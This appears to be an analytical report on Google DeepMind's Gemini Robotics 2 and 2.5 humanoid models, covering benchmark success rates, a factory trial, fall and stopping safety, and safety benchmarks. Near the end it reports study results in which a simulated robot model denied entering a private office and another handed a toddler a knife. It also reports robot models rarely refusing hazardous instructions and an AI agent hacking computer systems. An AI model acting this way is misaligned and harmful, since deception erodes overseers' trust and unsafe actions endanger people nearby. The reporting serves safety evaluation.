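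| What the planner directed | ER 1.6 | ER 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A human teleoperator | 63.6% | 74.0% |
| A VLA on a real robot | 48.6% | 60.0% |
| A VLA in simulation | 37.4% | 42.9% |

With a real VLA, the newer planner raised the score by more than 11 percentage points. Some failures that look like clumsy movement may therefore come from the planner's instructions.

ER 2 scored 74% when a person controlled the movements, 14 points higher than when a VLA did. Utomo attributes the difference to people's ability to recover from bad grasps and fill in what an instruction leaves out. Even with a VLA that moved as well as a human operator, ER 2 would still fall about a quarter short of a perfect score. The scores don't show how much of that shortfall is due to the planner and how much to the operator, or how ER 2 would do with a walking humanoid.

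DeepMind did not publish a success rate for the complete watering-can task. The closest figures are for picking up objects from a table, which doesn't include walking to the shelves or putting the can in the bin.

### Why the figures can't be compared with version 1.5

Gemini Robotics 1.5 did not control the legs, so it could not crouch to pick things up from the floor. In that sense, Gemini Robotics 2's 45.7% success rate is clearly progress. It is much harder to tell whether Gemini Robotics 2 is better than 1.5 at table-top work, which both can do.

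DeepMind's main results for Gemini Robotics 1.5 were progress scores, which gave partial credit, while the July figures for Gemini Robotics 2 are success rates. For example, a robot might try ten times to put a cube in a bag, succeeding four times, picking up the cube but failing to bag it four times, and achieving nothing twice. If picking up the cube earns half a point, the robot's progress score is 0.6, but its success rate is 40%.

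DeepMind published some success rates for Gemini Robotics 1.5 on Apollo, for tasks that only another robot had been trained on, but it has not published July results for those tasks.

The robot and its hands probably changed along with the model, so if Gemini Robotics 2 did better at grasping a bottle, the improvement could come from the fingers.

A fair test would run both models on the same Apollo 2 with the same hands, objects, starting positions, instructions and time limit. Each model would get the same amount of training on the tasks. The testers would alternate between the models, as DeepMind did in its tests of 1.5. People who didn't know which model was running would judge the attempts by the same definition of success.

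The first part of the test would use only objects the robot can reach from where it stands, to show whether learning to control the legs had made the model worse at using the robot's hands. The second part would use objects on the floor and on distant shelves. Because Gemini Robotics 1.5 controls only the upper body, the testers could add separate walking software to it. The comparison would then show how much is gained by controlling the legs and hands together.

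It would also help to test Gemini Robotics 2 on the same table-top tasks twice, once with the robot standing freely and once with its hips held in a frame. If it scored higher in the frame, the difference would show how much balancing interferes with handling objects.

Comparing the two models' success rates would take many more attempts than the July figures seem to be based on. If one model succeeded 70% of the time and the other 80%, testers would need about 290 attempts with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

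DeepMind's success rates are also hard to compare with its competitors'. In August 2026, Utomo looked for success percentages from other companies and found none from Figure, Tesla or Unitree. Physical Intelligence had published results relative to a baseline. Academic teams do publish success rates, but for their own tasks. For example, the HuMI humanoid succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts to kneel and pick up a ring toy, while DeepMind's floor test may have covered more kinds of object.

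### What Gemini Robotics 2.5 improved

DeepMind tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 on more than 200 tasks before releasing it in November. It succeeded 30% to 100% more often than an earlier baseline model, depending on the type of task, and worked 20% to 30% faster. These are relative increases, so a 100% increase means the success rate doubled, for example from 35% to 70%.

智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, gives results for seven tasks.

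| Task | Baseline model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pick up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Close the lid of a black toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging cup and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untie a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hang up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Brush rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% |

The seven tasks improved more than is typical of the whole set. The cup task has the smallest relative increase in the table, yet its success rate rose to about two and a half times the baseline. DeepMind reports a doubling for the types of task that improved most.

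The success rates for dustpan work, 32% in July and 52% in November, do not measure the same thing, so they don't show an improvement. The baseline model in the November test scored 0%, which means that either it was not the July model or the task was different.

The baseline failed every attempt at five of the seven tasks, possibly because it had little or no training on them. If so, part of the improvement comes from new training examples. 智东西 reports that DeepMind used Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, to create thousands of simulated practice runs from images of real scenes. DeepMind also used Argon to analyze videos of failed attempts and suggest causes, and tested possible fixes in simulation and on real robots.

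All seven tasks mainly use the arms and hands. Google DeepMind promotes stepping, squatting and bending on its product page for 2.5 but gives no success rates for them. The July figure of 45.7% therefore appears to be the latest available for picking things up from the floor, and it is unclear whether 2.5 does any better.

### The test at Mercedes-Benz

In a trial with Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz, Apollo 2 succeeded 96% of the time under Gemini Robotics 2.5. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技), says the trial took place on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany.

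In a job called kitting, Apollo 2 took metal brackets from a bin of loose parts in the order the production line needed them and put each into the matching container. It had to find the right part in the pile and grasp it without catching the parts around it. The ER model kept track of the sequence while 2.5 controlled the arms and hands.

The 96% is therefore a result for upper-body work. 智东西's account mentions no walking, crouching or lifting from the floor. The trial shows that a humanoid can do a repetitive job reliably in a real factory, a harder setting than a laboratory, but not that whole-body control is equally reliable.

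The model also received extra training. Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said it improved markedly after only a few weeks of this training and performed slightly worse when the robot moved to the real production line, 智东西 reports. The small drop is encouraging, because moving a robot from a practice area to a factory often exposes weaknesses. However, Cardenas's company makes the robot, and 智东西 gives no figures for the drop.

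According to 凤凰网科技, DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, how long the task took or the pace of the line. The precision of the 96% figure depends heavily on the number of trials. The 95% confidence interval would be 80% to 99% for 24 successes in 25 attempts, but 94% to 97% for 480 in 500.

It is also unclear what counted as one attempt. If it was a single bracket, a 96% success rate would leave only about 66% of ten-bracket containers free of errors (0.96¹⁰). If it was a whole container, the robot was much more accurate than 96% with each bracket.

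One reader quoted by 智东西 says the 4% of attempts that fail are what matter on an assembly line. How much they matter depends on the type of failure. A robot that drops a bracket and picks up another loses a few seconds, but if it puts the wrong bracket in a container, that bracket could reach a worker who needs a different part. 智东西 does not explain what went wrong in the failed attempts.

凤凰网科技 describes the kitting as autonomous, which should mean nobody was steering the robot remotely. People could still have refilled the bins, picked up dropped brackets or restarted the robot after an error, and neither outlet mentions whether they did. For a factory, how often someone has to step in may matter as much as the success rate. A robot that handles 100 brackets an hour and fails on 4% of them would need help about every 15 minutes if it could not recover by itself.

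## Safety when the robot can walk, bend and fall

People can work safely near a robot arm bolted to a bench by staying out of its reach, and a factory can fence it off. Apollo 2 can walk, so it can reach a person anywhere in a room. It can also fall on someone, and switching off its motors may make it fall.

If the 75 kg robot's centre of mass drops by 0.8 m, the fall releases about 600 joules (75 × 9.8 × 0.8), as much as a 10 kg weight dropped from 6 m. If the robot toppled without bending, its head would hit the floor at about 7 m per second. Starting from a lean of five degrees, the fall would take a little over a second. Someone standing 1.5 m away might be out of reach of its hands but still in the path of its head. A robot with limp joints would fold at the knees and land closer to its feet.

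### Safe movements and safe instructions

Physical safety covers how hard the robot pushes, how fast it moves and whether it stays upright. DeepMind uses the term "semantic safety" for judging whether an action is sensible in its setting.

A robot can be good at moving safely but bad at judging whether a task is safe, or the reverse. If someone asks Apollo 2 to put a full watering can on a shelf above a power strip, it could do so with slow, gentle, well-balanced movements and still cause an electric shock. A request for a towel is harmless, but the robot could trip over a rug while fetching it and fall on the person who asked.

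Walking makes both kinds of safety harder. Arms bolted to a bench mostly handle what people put in front of them, so a developer can check the bench for hazards in advance. A robot that walks through a house will come across stairs, pets and hot pans that nobody mentioned in the instruction.

### DeepMind's layers

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens only when a hazard gets through every slice. DeepMind groups the safeguards into semantic, physical and operational safety. It wrote that page for Gemini Robotics 1.5. For Gemini Robotics 2, Parada describes the same general approach of combining traditional physical measures with AI safeguards.

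In its model card for On-Device 2, Google DeepMind recommends three safety layers to developers: an ER model that judges whether actions are safe, low-level controllers that handle balance, force and collision-free movement, and safety mechanisms specific to the robot's hardware. The table applies these layers to the watering-can errand, using illustrative examples, and adds operating rules as a fourth layer.

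| Layer | What it could do | What could still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ER model | Refuse to put the can above a power strip; stop the robot when a child comes close | A sudden stumble |
| Low-level controllers | Keep the robot upright; limit the force of its hands | A gentle movement with a dangerous result |
| Hardware | Limit the motors' strength; cut the power in an emergency | A fall after the power goes off |
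| Operating rules | Keep untrained people out of the room | Someone walks in anyway |

ER 2 is poorly suited to responding to a stumble. Unlike a VLA, it has no dedicated input for joint positions. A developer could send them as text, but ER 2 would probably still react too late. Preventing a fall therefore depends mainly on a fast controller.

### Stopping a robot that has to balance

According to Parada, ER 2 can trigger "safety tool calls" and bring the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. A tool call is a request to run a function supplied by the developer. The ER model determines when to stop, and other software controls what the robot's joints do.

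Machinery engineers distinguish three ways of stopping, and each has a different effect on a humanoid.

| Kind of stop | Bolted arm | Standing humanoid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cut the power immediately | Brakes hold the joints in place | Its knees may buckle; with locked joints, it can still topple if its weight isn't over its feet |
| Halt under control, then cut the power | The arm slows down and the brakes engage | It first has to reach a stable pose, for example by sitting or kneeling |
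| Halt under control and keep the power on | The arm holds its position | It stands still but keeps balancing, so its legs may move |

Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 "successfully halts a humanoid robot when a person is nearby" and resumes work only once the area is clear. Because the robot restarts by itself, its motors probably stay on during the stop. If so, when someone bumps into the halted robot, it might step towards them to keep its balance. Hansen and Xu don't specify whether the humanoid was walking when ER 2 halted it. Stopping a walking robot is harder, because it may need another step before it can stand still.

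Freezing in place can also be the wrong response, for example when a robot is holding a heavy box over someone's feet or blocking the only door. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal from the company Wybe Labs for authorising robots, sets out a longer sequence for when something goes wrong. The robot secures whatever it is holding, announces its status, withdraws to a safe position, notifies the person responsible and waits. This suits a humanoid carrying a full watering can better than an instant halt, but the robot can only withdraw if its legs still work.

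### How well ER 2 detects people

DeepMind compared ER 2 with its predecessor, ER 1.6, and with two general-purpose models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Utomo lists the scores from DeepMind's chart.

| Test | ER 1.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | ER 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following safety instructions | 47.2% | 91.4% | 95.9% | 97.9% |
| Human proximity, 1 m | 51.1% | 83.4% | 77.1% | 93.0% |

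The safety instruction test measures whether a model stays within physical constraints while it reasons about a task, and the proximity test measures whether it detects people nearby. The error rate fell from 52.8% with ER 1.6 to 2.1% with ER 2 on safety instructions, and from 48.9% to 7% on proximity. DeepMind had released ER 1.6 only in April 2026, and Utomo points out that this specialist robotics model did worse on both tests than the general-purpose models.

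What the 93% means for safety depends on the type of error. If every error were a missed person, the robot would fail to notice about one person in fourteen. If every error were a false alarm and ER 2 checked one image a second, the robot would stop for no reason about every 14 seconds. If the errors were independent, checks of two images would both miss a person only 0.5% of the time (0.07²), but a person half hidden behind a shelf in one image is likely to be half hidden in the next.

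Speed matters as much as accuracy. Utomo reports that the version of ER 2 for live video accepts at most one image a second. A person walking briskly, at 1.6 m per second, could cross the whole 1 m zone between two images, in about 0.6 seconds.

To avoid contact, the robot has to start stopping while the person is still far enough away:

distance = person's speed × (detection time + stopping time) + robot's speed × detection time + robot's stopping distance.

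Suppose the robot walks at 0.4 m per second and takes 0.8 seconds and 0.2 m to stop. If the model receives one image a second and takes half a second to respond, detection could take 1.5 seconds. The required distance is then 1.6 × 2.3 + 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.2, or about 4.5 m. A dedicated sensor that reacts in 0.1 seconds would reduce it to about 1.7 m. Neither distance includes the extra room needed if the robot falls forward. Apart from the limit of one image a second, these numbers are invented, and DeepMind may use a faster connection on its own robots.

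Google DeepMind wrote that the equivalent feature in version 1.5 "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A system is safety-rated when its maker has shown, to a recognised standard, that it very rarely fails in a dangerous way. A developer could use ER 2 to make a robot behave more cautiously around people and rely on a simple safety-rated sensor as the final safeguard.

### What ASIMOV-Agentic tests

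With Gemini Robotics 2, DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for models that direct a robot by calling a VLA and other tools. It is a public dataset, so other companies can run it on their own models. Hansen and Xu list four abilities that it covers, illustrated here with invented examples:

- **Enforcing safety constraints.** The robot may lift at most 25 kg, and someone asks it to carry a 40 kg sack.
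- **Monitoring the environment.** A child enters the room while the robot is carrying a full can.
- **Assessing physical feasibility.** The user wants the can on a shelf that the robot can't reach.
- **Seeking human clarification.** The instruction mentions "the green bin", and there are two.

Parada's example of the first ability is refusing "unsafe tool calls from a VLA". Since the ER model calls the VLA, she probably means that the ER model should block an unsafe action before the VLA carries it out.

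Legs make it much harder to judge whether a task is feasible, because a humanoid may be able to reach a shelf only in a posture it can't hold. If a model wrongly classifies such a task as feasible, the robot could fall even though the task didn't look dangerous.

As Utomo notes, DeepMind put the ASIMOV-Agentic scores in a separate document, *Gemini Robotics 2: Safety Technical Report*. The launch posts don't include them. The proximity and safety-instruction scores come from other tests.

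Those two tests probably used images, video and text rather than live robots, since DeepMind could run them on general-purpose models from other companies. An earlier version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, worked this way. Eide and Holt describe its three parts as using text, images or video to judge the risk of injury, staying within the limits of a particular robot body, and noticing danger as it develops in a video. The launch posts include only one safety result that clearly involved a humanoid's body, the halted humanoid, and give no success rate for it.

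On ASIMOV-2.0, every major model violated constraints at least 30% of the time when it had to consider a robot's limits, physics and images together, according to Eide and Holt. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, and newer ones may do much better. The tested models also understood danger better in text than in video or when choosing actions, so a robot safety score based on written questions may overstate how safely a model will act.

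### A small model outside its tested range

A robot running On-Device 2 could easily lack some of these layers. Google DeepMind tested the model mainly on standing two-armed tasks, so it puts the risks of mobile robots and whole-body control outside the model's scope. For particular robots, the company tracked collision rates, movement quality and how well the model handled unfamiliar conditions, but the model card does not mention falls.

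The scope is a warning and doesn't prevent anyone from putting the model on a humanoid. CLIFT did this with the first On-Device model. A developer who did the same with On-Device 2 would have to assess the risk of falls without much help from DeepMind's tests.

Developers use ER 2 through Google's online services, so an offline robot running On-Device 2 couldn't call it to check whether an action is safe. The robot would need another planner on its own hardware, and Eide and Holt report that smaller on-device models scored lower than large cloud models in ASIMOV-2.0. On-Device 2 outputs only movements. Google DeepMind presents this as an advantage because the model can't produce harmful text, but it also can't produce a text explanation when it doesn't carry out an instruction.

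In the model card for ER 2, the planner, Google DeepMind tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work, including healthcare, transportation and other settings where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Yet on its product page for Gemini Robotics 2, the company describes the system's response to everyday commands as "ideal for instructing robots through volatile, hazardous environments." The conflict is smaller if the robot enters a hazardous place so that people don't have to. But in almost any shared workplace, a 75 kg humanoid could fall on a co-worker, which seems to fit the model card's description of a safety-critical use.

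### The missing standard for balancing robots

Existing standards cover much of robots' physical safety. Eide and Holt list ISO 10218, revised in 2025, for industrial robots and ISO 13482, from 2014, for personal care robots. These address issues such as collision forces and emergency stops.

ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that balance actively, is still in development. In September 2026, Eide and Holt listed it as a committee draft, the stage when national standards bodies comment on the text. A full draft normally then goes out for public review and a vote before publication. Until then, companies can apply the older standards to a humanoid's arms and hands, but there is no finished international standard written for machines that may fall when they lose power.

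Even a finished standard would not make Apollo 2 safe everywhere. Reichwein (2026), who runs a company in the field, points out in *The Qualification Doesn't Transfer* that the revised ISO 10218 treats safe collaboration as a property of the application, meaning the robot together with its task, tools and surroundings. Under this approach, a safety assessment for sorting brackets in a factory would not cover the same robot carrying knives in a kitchen. Assessing safety this way takes much more work when a model can attempt many tasks in many rooms.

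Eide and Holt would go further and authorise one robot for one type of task at one site. For largely independent work near people in places such as care homes, they propose at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, which allows one intervention in 400 hours. They acknowledge that they chose the thresholds by judgement, and their company develops the certification scheme.

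### Outside concerns and DeepMind's reply

Wired's July report on Gemini Robotics 2, which Fast Feed reposted, warns that advanced AI models controlling robots have behaved in unexpected and sometimes dangerous ways. It also mentions an unreleased OpenAI agent that hacked several computer systems. Parada agreed that safety becomes "even more pressing" as robots enter more kinds of situations, because those situations bring more uncertainty. She said DeepMind applies guardrails to each model layer and pointed to ASIMOV-Agentic, which checks whether a command would have a harmful or uncertain outcome.

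Her reply is more about the planner's decisions than the robot's body. Even with good guardrails on each model, a factory would not know how often Apollo 2 falls or how close it gets to people before it stops. Engadget notes that Google has no immediate plans for consumer robots, which gives DeepMind time to collect these figures before the robots work around children or visitors.

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford argued in *Science Robotics* that efforts to align AI with human values are "falling dangerously short" in robots, according to GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026).

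Recent tests support them. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first with written descriptions and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models were nearly always safe in the written version, but in the simulation they often misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs, and in 62 of 100 runs Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had.

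The researchers didn't test ER 2, and they designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the results don't show how often a real robot would do such things. But they are a good reason not to treat a planner's score on recorded material as its score in a moving robot, where it has to identify for itself the room it is in and what it is holding.

In the RoboHarm benchmark, three models controlling real two-armed robots received five deliberately hazardous instructions. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the models explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials, and that 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. If the trials were evenly divided among models and tasks, that model refused that task every time and almost never refused any other.

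None of the three was a Gemini model, but *Inspect Robots* (2026) tests six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, on four of the RoboHarm instructions. Gemini and three others refused to mutilate a human-shaped doll in most trials. ER 2 might respond differently, because Gemini 3.8 Flash is a general-purpose model and ER 2 builds on the older 3.5 Flash. In November, DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, an open-source benchmark of how well robotics models resist attempts to bypass their safety rules, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026).

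Popular AI concludes from RoboHarm that refusals are a weak safety boundary and that the machine needs hard limits. Two arms bolted in place can have simple limits, such as a cap on force and a switch that cuts the power. A humanoid's arms can have the same force cap, but its legs need enough strength to recover from a stumble. Cutting the power is safe only if the robot can get into a stable position first.
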